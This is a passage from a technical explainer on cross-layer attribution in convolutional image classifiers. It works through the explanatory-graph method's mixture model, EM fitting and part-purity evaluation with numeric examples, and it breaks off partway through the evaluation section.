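# Explaining one layer of a convolutional network by another: explanatory graphs and cross-layer attribution

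## Filters, feature maps and what it means to explain one layer by another

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a series of layers. Each layer applies a set of learned pattern detectors, called filters, to the output of the layer before. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, such as "horse" or "bee eater". Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to textures, object parts and whole objects. Filters learn these responses in training rather than being programmed with them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a filter responds to and why.

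Most explanations of such classifiers mark the input pixels that raised or lowered a class score. A smaller body of work explains a filter in one layer by the filters in an earlier layer that drive it, and presents the result as a graph whose nodes represent internal features and whose edges link features at different layers.

### How a filter combines the layer below

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A first-layer filter is a small block of weights, say 3 × 3 positions across all three grids. The network lays this block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it moves the block along and repeats. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map, and one position in that grid is a unit. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and these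 are the input grids of the next layer. (Many papers say "channel" for a filter, and use "neuron" loosely for either a filter or a unit.)

Because the operation consists of multiplying and adding, it splits cleanly by lower filter. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, write the response of filter $j$ as a sum with one term for each filter $i$ in the layer below:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_{j,i}$$

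Here $X_i$ is the feature map of lower filter $i$, $K_{j,i}$ is the slice of filter $j$'s weights that applies to that map, and $*$ is the sliding multiply-and-add. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, which doesn't come from any lower filter. Each term is a grid showing how much lower filter $i$ adds to or subtracts from the sum for filter $j$ at each position. Many edge scores in cross-layer graphs reduce such a grid to one number or extend the same decomposition over several layers.

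The network then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if three lower filters have responses of 2, 3 and 0 at one position, and their weights are 1, −0.5 and 4, the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5. The filter with the largest weight contributes nothing, and the filter with the strongest response lowers the sum. If that response rises from 3 to 5, the sum becomes −0.5 and the ReLU turns it into 0. A small change in any of the three lower responses then leaves the output at 0, so this filter passes no change to the layers above.

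Between some of the convolutions, a pooling layer shrinks the feature maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Pooling discards exact position and enlarges the receptive fields of later units. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters, it is 3 pixels across in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third; after one pooling step, each further layer adds four pixels instead of two. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels across, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images the network normally takes.

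The theoretical receptive field overstates how much of the image influences a unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the effective receptive field has a Gaussian distribution and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, point out that an accurate estimate of the field helps people understand what a filter represents, because it shows them which patch of the image to look at. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, compute the region separately for each image, because the field's general size does not identify which pixels made a unit respond to a given one.

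Three networks recur in this literature, usually in versions trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG-16 is a plain chain of thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has fifty layers and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the convolutions in between. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has nine modules that each run convolutions of several sizes side by side. As *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* notes, VGG has a single path from input to output, while ResNet and Inception have several. In VGG-16, anything that reaches a filter from two layers down has to pass through the layer between, but in ResNet-50 a graph that links only neighbouring layers can miss what a skip connection carried past them.

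### Heat maps and cross-layer explanations

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high "horse" score. An input-output attribution method assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to that score and displays the numbers as a heat map, which might highlight the head and legs. Cross-layer attribution can instead start from a filter, such as a late one that responds to horse heads, and assign each filter some layers below a number for its contribution to that response. The largest contributions might come from filters that respond to muzzles, ears and short brown fur.

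Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use about the simplest score of this kind. They multiply each lower response by the gradient of the later filter's total response, and add up the products over all positions $p$ of the lower feature map:

$$S_{i \to j} = \sum_{p} X_i(p)\,\frac{\partial \sum_q Y_j(q)}{\partial X_i(p)}$$

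The gradient is the rate at which the later filter's total (summed over its own positions $q$) would change with that lower-layer response. For two adjacent layers, and before the ReLU, the formula returns exactly the terms of the convolution sum, which are 2, −1.5 and 0 in the small example. The formula becomes useful when several layers lie in between, because the terms can then no longer be read off directly.

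*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of why it helps to know which filters were relevant, using a network that estimates age from a face. For three people of very different ages, the heat map highlighted the same place, the eyes, but the relevant filters differed. For the child they responded to large irises and round eyes, for the young adult to visible white of the eye and eyebrows, and for the oldest person to wrinkles and tear sacs. The heat maps were correct but nearly useless, because they showed where the network had detected something but not what it was.

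Naming the relevant filters helps explain a network's output, and linking them across layers explains more. In VGG-16, Achtibat's group traced a late filter, which they labelled "animal on branch", to lower filters for horizontal wood, knobby brown texture and colourful feathers. Hohman's group found that InceptionV1 recognises a tench, a yellow-brown fish, partly through a filter for hands holding fish, which draws on filters for scales, people and fish. A heat map could well have highlighted the fingers too, but it would not have shown that the network has a single feature joining hand and fish. The labels are people's interpretations of example images, and someone else might choose different ones.

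Inhibition is even harder to see from outside the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in InceptionV1 that responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) stress that the same features in the opposite positions inhibit the detector. A pixel score adds together the effects of all the routes from that pixel to the output, so strong positive and negative effects can cancel out and make the pixel look irrelevant.

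None of this is enough to make the internal scores trustworthy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the methods used to produce heat maps can also be applied to internal layers, where they raise the same concerns. Different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some give nearly the same explanation even when the network's parameters change.

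### What a node is, how an edge gets its score, and what the graph covers

Building such a graph requires deciding what counts as a node. A filter is the obvious choice. Hohman's group makes every filter in InceptionV1's nine modules a node, which gives a full graph of a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges before any trimming. Other graphs use smaller nodes, either single units or, in an explanatory graph, one of several part patterns within a filter. Still others define a node across many filters. At each position, a layer with 512 filters yields 512 numbers, which together mark a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. Kim and colleagues use concept vectors, which are directions in that space that they find by clustering or with sparse autoencoders. The choice of node has long dominated work on vision. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) contrasts this with research on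 language models, where methods have converged on finding the edges, or connections, that a behaviour needs.

Methods differ even more in how they define edges. Olah's group uses the network's own weights, so an edge between two filters is a small grid with one weight for each relative position (5 × 5 for their curve detectors). Hohman's group computes the contribution map $X_i * K_{j,i}$ and keeps its maximum. They reason that a classifier depends on how strongly a "dog ear" is present, whereas a sum might reflect how many places contain one. Other methods use gradients, pass a share of the output score backwards, or set the lower filter to zero and measure what changes higher up.

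As Zhang and Zhu define it, an edge in an explanatory graph means that two part patterns in adjacent layers respond together and keep a stable spatial relation. Two patterns can do this on every horse in a dataset without either one causing the other to respond. Arrows mean different things in these papers, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing the diagrams.

Weights are the same for every image, but contributions vary, as the small example showed, so a graph of contributions describes either one image or a summary of many. The "animal on branch" graph describes one photograph of a bee eater. Hohman's group instead builds one graph per class. For each image and each filter, it records the five most influential filters in the layer below, then counts how often each pair occurs across the class. They argue that inspecting graphs image by image soon becomes tedious and leaves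 the user to find the common elements by hand. Kim and colleagues want to trace the evidence in individual images, including misclassified ones, and a class summary cannot show this. A class graph can also mislead. If half the horse photographs show the animal from the front and half from the side, the graph may connect both sets of lower filters to one later filter, although no single photograph used both.

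### Why one filter may not be one feature

Explaining one layer by another is simplest when each filter stands for one thing, but filters are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is filter 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle shared property explained this and concluded that it did not, because synthetic images that maximise the response contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. They also point out that if a filter with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single edge between them in a graph stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

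Cross-layer attribution can reveal polysemantic filters, which have more than one meaning. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found that filter 1660 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". For each class, they averaged the contributions of every filter in the layer below, then compared the two lists. The cosine similarity was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the same lower filters contributed in the same proportions. Filter 1660 therefore relies on largely different lower filters for the two classes, and a node with one averaged set of incoming edges would describe neither. Hesse and colleagues called a filter polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5, a cut-off they picked by hand, and their test only detects meanings that belong to different classes.

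In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has filters, with each feature spread over several filters. In InceptionV1, for example, layer mixed4c contains a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several filters that mostly respond to dogs. Olah's group suggests that this saves filters and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) later produced the effect in small ReLU networks, but cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

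*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0. If each feature is independently present with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 images when $p$ is 1 per cent.

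According to the same survey, polysemantic filters are not proof of superposition. For example, two filters might each respond to a different feature. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both filters respond to both features, but only because the filter axes no longer line up with the feature directions. Those directions are still at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, and reversing the rotation fully separates them again.

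In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how common the mismatch between filters and concepts is. They tested hundreds of labelled concepts, from colours to object parts, mainly in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. For each concept, they compared the best single filter with a learned weighted combination of all the filters in the layer. In the last convolutional layer, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts, and detected its presence at least as well for 88.1 per cent. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or were very small objects. For most categories of concept, detection kept improving until the combination included about 50 filters.

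Concepts also often shared a filter. About 15 per cent of first-layer filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing was inevitable, since the list held more than ten concepts per first-layer filter. A shared filter is also not necessarily polysemantic. One that was used for sheep, horses and cows appeared to respond to a single feature, the torsos of farm animals.

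Polysemanticity and superposition cause different problems in a graph with one node per filter. A polysemantic filter's node has edges that mix unrelated causes. A feature in superposition has no node of its own, and its influence passes through nodes labeled for other features, so an edge leaving one of InceptionV1's dog detectors may carry evidence of a car. Splitting each filter into several nodes can help with the mixed edges, but it cannot reassemble a feature spread across a dozen filters.

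## The explanatory graph: modelling a filter's activations as a mixture of part patterns

The explanatory graph splits each filter into several nodes, called part patterns, ideally one for each object part that the filter responds to. The papers' standard example is a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse, which the graph represents with separate nodes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via An Explanatory Graph*, after a 2017 preprint. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) followed in December with *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, a longer version that keeps the same model.

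The explanatory graph comes from fitting a statistical model to a trained network's feature maps. The fitting requires only a set of images and the network's responses to them in a few chosen layers, with no labels for parts such as heads or necks.

Three questions motivated the work: how many patterns can activate a filter, which patterns respond together, and how those patterns are positioned relative to one another. The fitted graph provides evidence about the last two, but it can't determine how many patterns a filter has, because the researchers choose that number before fitting the graph.

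### Parts that move together

For a given image, a filter's feature map may have several peaks, positions where the response is higher than in the surroundings. Some peaks mark parts of the object, and others come from textures or background clutter. Zhang and colleagues rely on a peak's position to tell them apart, because height alone isn't enough: a fence can excite a filter as strongly as a mane does.

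The method assumes that the parts of an object keep roughly the same arrangement from image to image. A horse's ear can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, but if the face lies 30 pixels further left than usual, the ear probably does too. An activation peak that marks a part should therefore keep a stable displacement from other parts that the network detects, while a peak from background clutter usually won't.

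Zhang and colleagues state this assumption differently in the two versions of the work. In the conference paper, they hold that other filters must respond at similar positions, to sub-regions of the same part. In the longer version, they assume only that the network usually has other filters for neighbouring parts. The weaker assumption fits the model better, because the equations allow any stable displacement.

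In practice, the method applies the assumption in reverse and counts anything that keeps a stable displacement as a part. This is a looser test, because background can pass it too. The grass under a horse's hooves stays below the horse across many pictures, so a filter that responds to grass could get a part pattern for it.

The other parts come from the layer above, because high layers usually respond to large, distinctive parts, whereas lower layers respond to small, simple shapes that are hard to tell apart on their own. For example, a short curved edge is probably an ear if it is just above a horse's face.

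### Treating responses as counts

A mixture model describes a collection of separate observations, and a feature map is a grid of numbers. Zhang and colleagues get from one to the other by treating each unit's response as a count of "activation entities" located at that unit:

$$F(x) = \beta \max(f_x, 0)$$

Here $f_x$ is the normalised response of unit $x$, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, a response of 3 counts as three observations of activation at the unit's position, a response of 0.5 counts as half an observation, and a negative response counts as none. The value of $\beta$ matters little because doubling it doubles every count and leaves the best-fitting positions unchanged.

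A unit's position, $p_x$, is a point on the input image. Feature maps in different layers have grids of different sizes, so Zhang and colleagues project each unit onto the image before comparing positions across layers.

Zhang and colleagues model every positive response, including weak ones, and contrast this with earlier work that examined only the strongest 0.5 per cent of a filter's activations. Zhang (2019) gives the broader motive in the lecture slides *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, arguing that visualisations show only the most salient information in a network, and that the real problem is to explain most of it, perhaps 70 to 90 per cent.

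Using counts in this way also means that the model describes where a filter's activation lies but takes the amount of activation as given. If a filter responds twice as strongly to one horse as to another, with the same spatial pattern, the model fits both images equally well per count and does not explain the difference in strength.

### The mixture for one filter

A mixture model treats each observation as coming from one of several sources, when it is unknown which one. For example, a statistician who has only a list of adult heights can model it as two overlapping bell curves, one for men and one for women, and then estimate how likely it is that a given height came from each.

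For the explanatory graph, the observations are counts of activation and the sources are a filter's part patterns. Zhang and colleagues add one more source, a noise component, for activation that no part pattern accounts for. If a filter has $N$ part patterns, the probability of a layer's feature maps $X$ for one image is

$$P(X \mid R, \theta) = \prod_{x} \left[ \sum_{V} \frac{1}{N+1}\, P(p_x \mid V, R, \theta) \right]^{F(x)}$$

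The sum runs over the $N$ part patterns of the filter that unit $x$ belongs to, plus the noise component. $R$ is the set of positions where the patterns of the layer above were found in this image. $\theta$ contains the parameters to be learned, which are each pattern's usual position and its neighbours in the layer above. The exponent $F(x)$ gives strong responses more weight, as if the observation had occurred $F(x)$ times.

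For the noise component, $P(p_x \mid V, R, \theta)$ is a constant, $\gamma\tau$, so noise is equally likely everywhere in the image. The factor $\gamma$ is a rough normalising constant that also multiplies the part patterns. It cancels in any comparison between sources, so $\tau$ determines how readily activation counts as noise.

Every source in this mixture has the same fixed share, $1/(N+1)$, whereas an ordinary mixture of Gaussians learns how common each source is. A part that appears in every picture therefore gets the same weight in advance as one that appears in a tenth of them, and fitting the model can't shrink the share of an unnecessary pattern. Nothing in the equation prevents two patterns of the same filter from fitting the same part either, so a filter with 20 nodes in the graph may well respond to fewer than 20 parts.

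### Gaussians that follow the layer above

Each part pattern $V$ has a prior position, $\mu_V$, which is roughly where it lies in a typical image. Suppose a horse's face usually lies 100 pixels from the left edge and its ear 120 pixels from it. If the face turns up at 70 in a particular image, the ear should be at about 120 − 100 + 70 = 90. In symbols, an upper pattern $V'$ with prior position $\mu_{V'}$, found at $p_{V'}$, predicts that $V$ will lie at

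$$\mu_{V' \to V} = \mu_V - \mu_{V'} + p_{V'}$$

Zhang and colleagues allow for some error by placing a Gaussian, or bell curve, on this predicted position:

$$P(p_x \mid p_{V'}, \theta) = \mathcal{N}(p_x \mid \mu_{V' \to V},\, \sigma_{V'}^2)$$

They estimate the variance $\sigma_{V'}^2$ from the data. The more the displacement changes between images, the larger the variance is.

A single upper pattern would be a fragile guide, so each node has $M$ neighbours in the layer above, a set that Zhang and colleagues write as $E_V$. They multiply the $M$ Gaussians together, each raised to the power $1/M$:

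$$P(p_x \mid V, R, \theta) = \gamma \prod_{V' \in E_V} \mathcal{N}(p_x \mid \mu_{V' \to V},\, \sigma_{V'}^2)^{1/M}$$

A product of Gaussians has the shape of another Gaussian. The logarithm of each one is a constant minus $(p_x - \mu_{V' \to V})^2 / 2\sigma_{V'}^2$, so the logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of squares. Adding up the terms in $p_x^2$ gives the new variance, and adding up the terms in $p_x$ gives the new centre. The result is

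$$P(p_x \mid V, R, \theta) \propto \mathcal{N}(p_x \mid \mu_V + \Delta_V,\, \tilde\sigma_V^2)$$

$$\Delta_V = \frac{\sum_{V'} (p_{V'} - \mu_{V'})/\sigma_{V'}^2}{\sum_{V'} 1/\sigma_{V'}^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma_V^2 = \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{V'} \frac{1}{\sigma_{V'}^2} \right)^{-1}$$

Each upper neighbour has shifted by $p_{V'} - \mu_{V'}$ from its usual place. $\Delta_V$ is the average of these shifts, with each neighbour weighted by its precision (one over its variance). The pattern's Gaussian then moves by $\Delta_V$.

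With positions measured as fractions of the image width, a face pattern might have shifted by −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a chest pattern by −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their precisions are 400 and 100, so the face gets four times the weight and the weighted average shift is −0.084. The merged variance is one over the mean precision, 1/250 = 0.004, giving a standard deviation of about 0.063.

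The power $1/M$ keeps the merged Gaussian about as wide as the original ones. Without this power, merging 15 neighbours with equal variances would produce a Gaussian narrower by a factor of almost four (the square root of 15), as if each neighbour were independent evidence. Neighbouring parts of one animal aren't independent, because they move together when the animal moves.

Averaging also limits the effect of one bad neighbour. If 14 of 15 equally precise neighbours have the right shift and one is off by 0.30, the predicted centre is off by only 0.02. However, the merged formula is written with a proportionality sign, which leaves out a factor that penalises disagreement. With standard deviations of 0.05, this factor lowers the height of the Gaussian to about a third, provided that $\gamma$ stays the same. The height of the noise component doesn't change, so the activation is more likely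 to be assigned to noise.

The top layer of the graph has no layer above it, so Zhang and colleagues connect its nodes to a dummy node fixed at zero. This turns each pattern's distribution into an ordinary Gaussian at a fixed place in the image. It works because they first crop every image to a box around the animal. In uncropped photographs, a horse's head could be anywhere, and a Gaussian at a fixed place would match it only by chance. The lower layers use only relative displacements, but the whole scheme depends on the top layer's fixed positions in the crop.

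### Fitting the graph from the top down

For each layer, Zhang and colleagues look for the prior positions and neighbours that make the observed feature maps most probable across all training images:

$$\arg\max_{\theta} \prod_{I} P(X^I \mid R^I, \theta)$$

Fitting starts with the top layer and finds where each of its patterns lies in every image. These positions become the $R$ in the equations for the next layer down, and so on to the bottom of the graph. The fit never returns to a higher layer, so if a top-layer pattern has been fitted to a patch of sky, evidence from lower layers can't correct it.

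Within a layer, we start out knowing neither where the patterns are nor which pattern each bit of activation belongs to, and we need each to work out the other. If we knew which activation belonged to a pattern, we could place the pattern at the average position of that activation, after allowing for the shifts.

The standard solution is expectation–maximisation, or EM, which starts from a guess and alternates between the two halves of the problem. In the expectation step, it computes how likely each source is to have produced each observation, given the current guess. These probabilities are called responsibilities. For pattern $V$ and unit $x$, the fixed shares cancel and the responsibility is

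$$r_V(x) = \frac{P(p_x \mid V, R, \theta)}{\gamma\tau + \sum_{U} P(p_x \mid U, R, \theta)}$$

where $U$ runs over the part patterns of the same filter. In the maximisation step, EM uses the responsibilities to improve the parameters, and then it starts again.

Zhang and colleagues replace the full maximisation with a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. With the merged Gaussian put into their update rule, the step becomes

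$$\mu_V \leftarrow \mu_V + \eta \sum_{I} \sum_{x} r_V(x)\, F(x)\, \frac{p_x - \mu_V - \Delta_V}{\tilde\sigma_V^2}$$

The fraction measures how far the activation lies from the position the model predicts in that image. Activation on either side of that position pulls the prior toward that side. The pull grows with the strength of the response and with the pattern's responsibility for it. The step size $\eta$ controls how far the prior moves in one round. The prior stops moving once the pulls balance over all the images.

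After moving the priors, the algorithm chooses each node's $M$ neighbours from the layer above, again to make the feature maps as probable as possible. It can't try every combination. In the VGG-16 graph, a node in the second layer from the top has 10,240 candidates for 15 places, which makes about $10^{48}$ possible sets. The algorithm instead uses a greedy search, which makes the best choice available at each step. This can miss a good set whose members help only in combination.

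Each node starts with a random prior position and the dummy node as its only neighbour. So in the first round, even the lower layers use fixed positions in the crop, and nodes are assigned real neighbours only at the end of that round. The algorithm repeats the whole cycle 20 times.

EM can settle on a local optimum instead of the best overall solution. The random starting positions and greedy search add to this risk, so two runs on the same network may produce different graphs. It is worth checking that a particular node or edge reappears from different random starting positions before interpreting it.

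### A worked example in one dimension

For example, in an image one unit wide, a filter might have two part patterns, a neck pattern with a prior position of 0.40 and a tail pattern with a prior position of 0.80. These names are only for convenience, and the fit doesn't use them. Both patterns share one neighbour in the layer above, a body pattern with a prior position of 0.50. In this image the body is at 0.40, a shift of −0.10, so the model expects the neck at 0.30 and the tail at 0.70.

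The filter's feature map has three peaks, at 0.32, 0.70 and 0.95. Suppose the last one comes from a fence post at the edge of the picture. Let the standard deviation be 0.05 and $\tau$ be 0.1, and treat each peak as a single unit.

A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a height of 7.98 at its centre. The peak at 0.32 lies 0.02 from the expected position of the neck, or 0.4 standard deviations, where the height is 7.98 × exp(−0.08) = 7.37. The tail's Gaussian is practically zero there, and the noise component is 0.1 everywhere. The neck's responsibility is therefore 7.37 / (7.37 + 0.1), or 98.7 per cent. The same calculation for the other peaks gives these responsibilities:

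| Peak | Neck (expected at 0.30) | Tail (expected at 0.70) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 98.7% | under 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 0.70 | under 0.01% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The model assigns the fence post to the noise component because the post lies five standard deviations from where the tail should be. The tail's Gaussian is only 0.00003 high there, far below 0.1.

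The neck peak is to the right of its expected position, at 0.32 rather than 0.30, so the update moves the neck's prior to the right. If this were the only image, the prior would rise from 0.40 and converge to about 0.42. In a real fit, all the training images contribute to the update. The tail's prior barely moves, because its peak is exactly at its expected position and its responsibility for the fence post is tiny.

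The neck's prior moves right even though the peak, at 0.32, is to the left of the prior, at 0.40. The horse's position already accounts for most of that gap. With fixed Gaussians at 0.40 and 0.80, the same peak would have moved the prior left. The fence post would also have been much harder to reject. It is 0.15, or three standard deviations, from 0.80, and the model would have assigned 47 per cent of it to the tail pattern.

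Responsibilities depend on position alone. If a fence post's response were ten times stronger, the same proportion would go to the noise component, and a faint response at 0.30 would still belong to the neck. By the equations, the noise component absorbs activation in unexpected places, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as absorbing textures and background. In this example, a peak goes mostly to noise if it lies more than about 0.15 from the nearest expected position, and a texture closer than that counts as part of the animal.

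The cut-off depends on the unit of length. If positions were in pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, the same Gaussian would have a standard deviation of 11.2 and a height of only 0.036 at its centre. With $\tau$ still at 0.1, noise would account for the larger share of every peak. The value 0.1 suits positions measured as fractions of the image width, as they are here, and anyone who reimplements the method in other units would have to rescale it.

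### Finding each pattern in an image

Once the graph has been fitted, Zhang and colleagues locate a part pattern in an image by choosing one unit from its filter's feature map. They give each unit a score that multiplies its response by the pattern's probability at that position, and pick the unit with the highest score:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} F(x)\, P(p_x \mid V, R, \theta)$$

The same rule supplies the positions $R$ during fitting.

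Suppose the unit at 0.32 has a response of 2, the unit at 0.70 has a response of 3, and the fence post has a response of 6. For the tail pattern, the unit at 0.70 scores 3 × 7.98 = 23.9, while the fence post scores about 0.0002 despite having twice the response. The fence post would score higher only if its response were roughly 270,000 times as strong as the tail's. For the neck pattern, the unit at 0.32 scores highest, at 14.7. A method that took the filter's highest peak would have chosen the fence post and missed both parts.

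The rule assigns a position to a part even when the part is missing. Suppose the horse's tail is hidden and the filter gives no response near 0.70. The highest remaining score for the tail pattern is the 0.0002 at the fence post, so the rule places the tail at 0.95. The low score is a good sign that the tail isn't there, and Zhang and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring patterns when they visualise an image. But the equations for the next layer down use the position without the score. They weight each upper neighbour by its variance, which is the same for every image, so a hidden tail counts as much as a visible one. In this image, the tail pattern's apparent shift is +0.15, when the horse has actually moved by −0.10. With 15 equally precise neighbours, this changes the predicted position of a lower pattern by only about 0.017. If half the animal is hidden, many neighbours could have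 wrong positions at once.

The method also assigns a unit to each pattern separately, so it can assign the same unit to two patterns of the same filter, even though they are supposed to represent different parts.

### Settings and the size of the graph

Zhang and colleagues kept the main settings at $\tau = 0.1$, $M = 15$ neighbours, $T = 20$ rounds and $\beta = 1$ throughout. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and retrained its convolutional layers to distinguish one kind of animal from background images. The graph therefore describes the retrained network, which may differ from the original VGG-16.

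They chose four of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers, the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth. Each has 512 filters. They assigned 40 patterns to every filter in the two lower layers and 20 to every filter in the two upper ones, which gives a graph of the following size:

| VGG-16 layer | Patterns per filter | Nodes | Edges to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteenth | 20 | 10,240 | none |
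| Twelfth | 20 | 10,240 | 153,600 |
| Tenth | 40 | 20,480 | 307,200 |
| Ninth | 40 | 20,480 | 307,200 |
| Total | | 61,440 | 768,000 |

A drawing of the full graph would be unreadable, so Zhang and colleagues illustrate a four-layer graph by showing only 1 per cent of the nodes, each with 10 per cent of its edges.

For ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152, they chose three layers, with 128, 256 and 512 filters, and assigned 40, 20 and 10 patterns per filter from the lowest layer to the highest, giving 5,120 nodes in each layer and 15,360 in total. They also fitted a three-layer graph to the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that compresses images and generates new ones, with 52, 26 and 13 patterns per filter. The method needs a network with convolutional feature maps, so it isn't limited to classifiers.

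These numbers of patterns are design choices, so a filter that responds to a single thing gets as many nodes as one that responds to a dozen. In the top ResNet layer, ten patterns share a feature map of only 7 × 7 = 49 units. Adjacent units are a seventh of the image width apart, almost three of the standard deviations in the worked example, so moving a pattern by one unit can decide whether it fits or counts as noise.

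### What an edge means

An edge in this graph links a part pattern to one of its 15 parents in the layer above, whose position helps to predict where the lower pattern will lie. Zhang presents the layers as patterns for large parts, then subparts, then smaller parts. With 15 parents, a pattern may belong to several overlapping parts at once, so the fitted graph is more interconnected than the tree this description suggests, in which a head contains an ear and an ear contains a curve.

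Zhang and colleagues say that an edge encodes both a stable displacement between two patterns and their co-activation, meaning that both respond in the same image. Only the displacement appears in the equations, and the Gaussian does not include the strength of the upper pattern's response. Co-activation affects the choice of edges indirectly. If an upper pattern is often missing when the lower one is present, the location rule will place it on stray activation in those images. Its displacement from the lower pattern will then vary, and the greedy search will tend to prefer a neighbour with a steadier displacement.

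The equations don't use the appearance of a part either, so two different things that activate the same filter at the same displacement from the same upper patterns will share a node. The filter in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts might cause this problem, if both usually fill the middle of the picture. Retraining a network on one kind of animal makes such mixtures less likely, but it also makes the resulting graph a poor test of whether the method can separate unrelated meanings.

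This is a class graph because its nodes and edges stay the same for every image of the category. Only the position and score of each pattern change between images. When a horse faces the other way, the edges are still the same, so many of the displacements will fit that image badly. A filter can have separate patterns for the two directions, each with its own neighbours, if the fit happens to find them.

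The algorithm takes as input the feature maps of one layer and the positions of the patterns in the layer above, and uses none of the network's weights or gradients. Two patterns can therefore have an edge even if the weight between their filters is zero, for instance because one responds to eyes and the other to muzzles. Conversely, a lower filter that strongly drives an upper one may have no edge to it if the relative positions of their patterns vary.

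Edges can also skip over parts of the computation. In VGG-16, the graph directly links patterns in the tenth and twelfth layers, although a pooling step and another convolutional layer lie between them. In the ResNets, the chosen layers are much further apart. The fit can span these gaps because it uses only two sets of positions for the same images. The algorithm would even draw edges between patterns that move together in upper feature maps from VGG-16 and lower ones from ResNet-50, although neither network passes any signal to the other.

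## How well part patterns match object parts, and what the explanatory graph omits

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a part pattern marks the same part of an animal from one image to the next. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and the VAE-GAN encoder, with 37 animal categories from three datasets: 30 from ILSVRC Animal-Part, six from Pascal VOC Part, and one from CUB200-2011, whose bird photographs they treat as a single category. Birds appear in all three datasets, so they count three times in the total. They chose animals because animals' bodies bend, which makes their parts harder to locate than those of a rigid object.

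### Do nodes mark the same part every time?

As part of the evidence, Zhang and colleagues drew heat maps of the highest-scoring patterns and compared them with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that highlights the image regions behind a class score. The pattern maps covered the whole animal fairly evenly, while Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts. This difference doesn't favour either method. If a classifier relies on the head alone, the explanatory graph will still mark the legs, because its equations don't include the class score.

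In another demonstration, they set every response in a feature map to zero except at the units chosen by the top 10 per cent of patterns, then used a separate network to turn the trimmed map back into an image. The animal was still visible, but most of the background was gone. A more direct test would have been to pass the trimmed map through the rest of the classifier and check whether the class score dropped, but they don't report doing this.

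To measure part purity, Zhang and colleagues asked human raters to judge what proportion of a node's detections showed the same object part. This test and the next one used only birds. The raters saw each node's highest-scoring images, which together made up about 30 per cent of its total score. The raters also judged two baselines, a filter's whole feature map and its single highest peak. Zhang and colleagues report that the nodes represented explicit parts, whereas each raw filter mixed several.

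The purity test supports the idea of splitting a filter, but only for its strongest detections. Zhang and colleagues set out to explain weak responses as well as strong ones, but the raters didn't see the images that supplied the other 70 per cent of each node's score. The comparison with the baselines is also uneven. They averaged the baselines over all the filters in a layer, but for the graph they added an average over the same number of its highest-scoring nodes. In VGG-16, this compares the best 512 of 20,480 nodes with all 512 filters.

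Their other measure, location instability, uses landmarks that people have placed on each bird's head, back and tail. For each image, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance $d$ from the node's chosen position to each landmark, as a fraction of the image diagonal. They then took the standard deviation of each distance over the images and averaged the three:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d^{\text{head}})}+\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d^{\text{back}})}+\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d^{\text{tail}})}\right)$$

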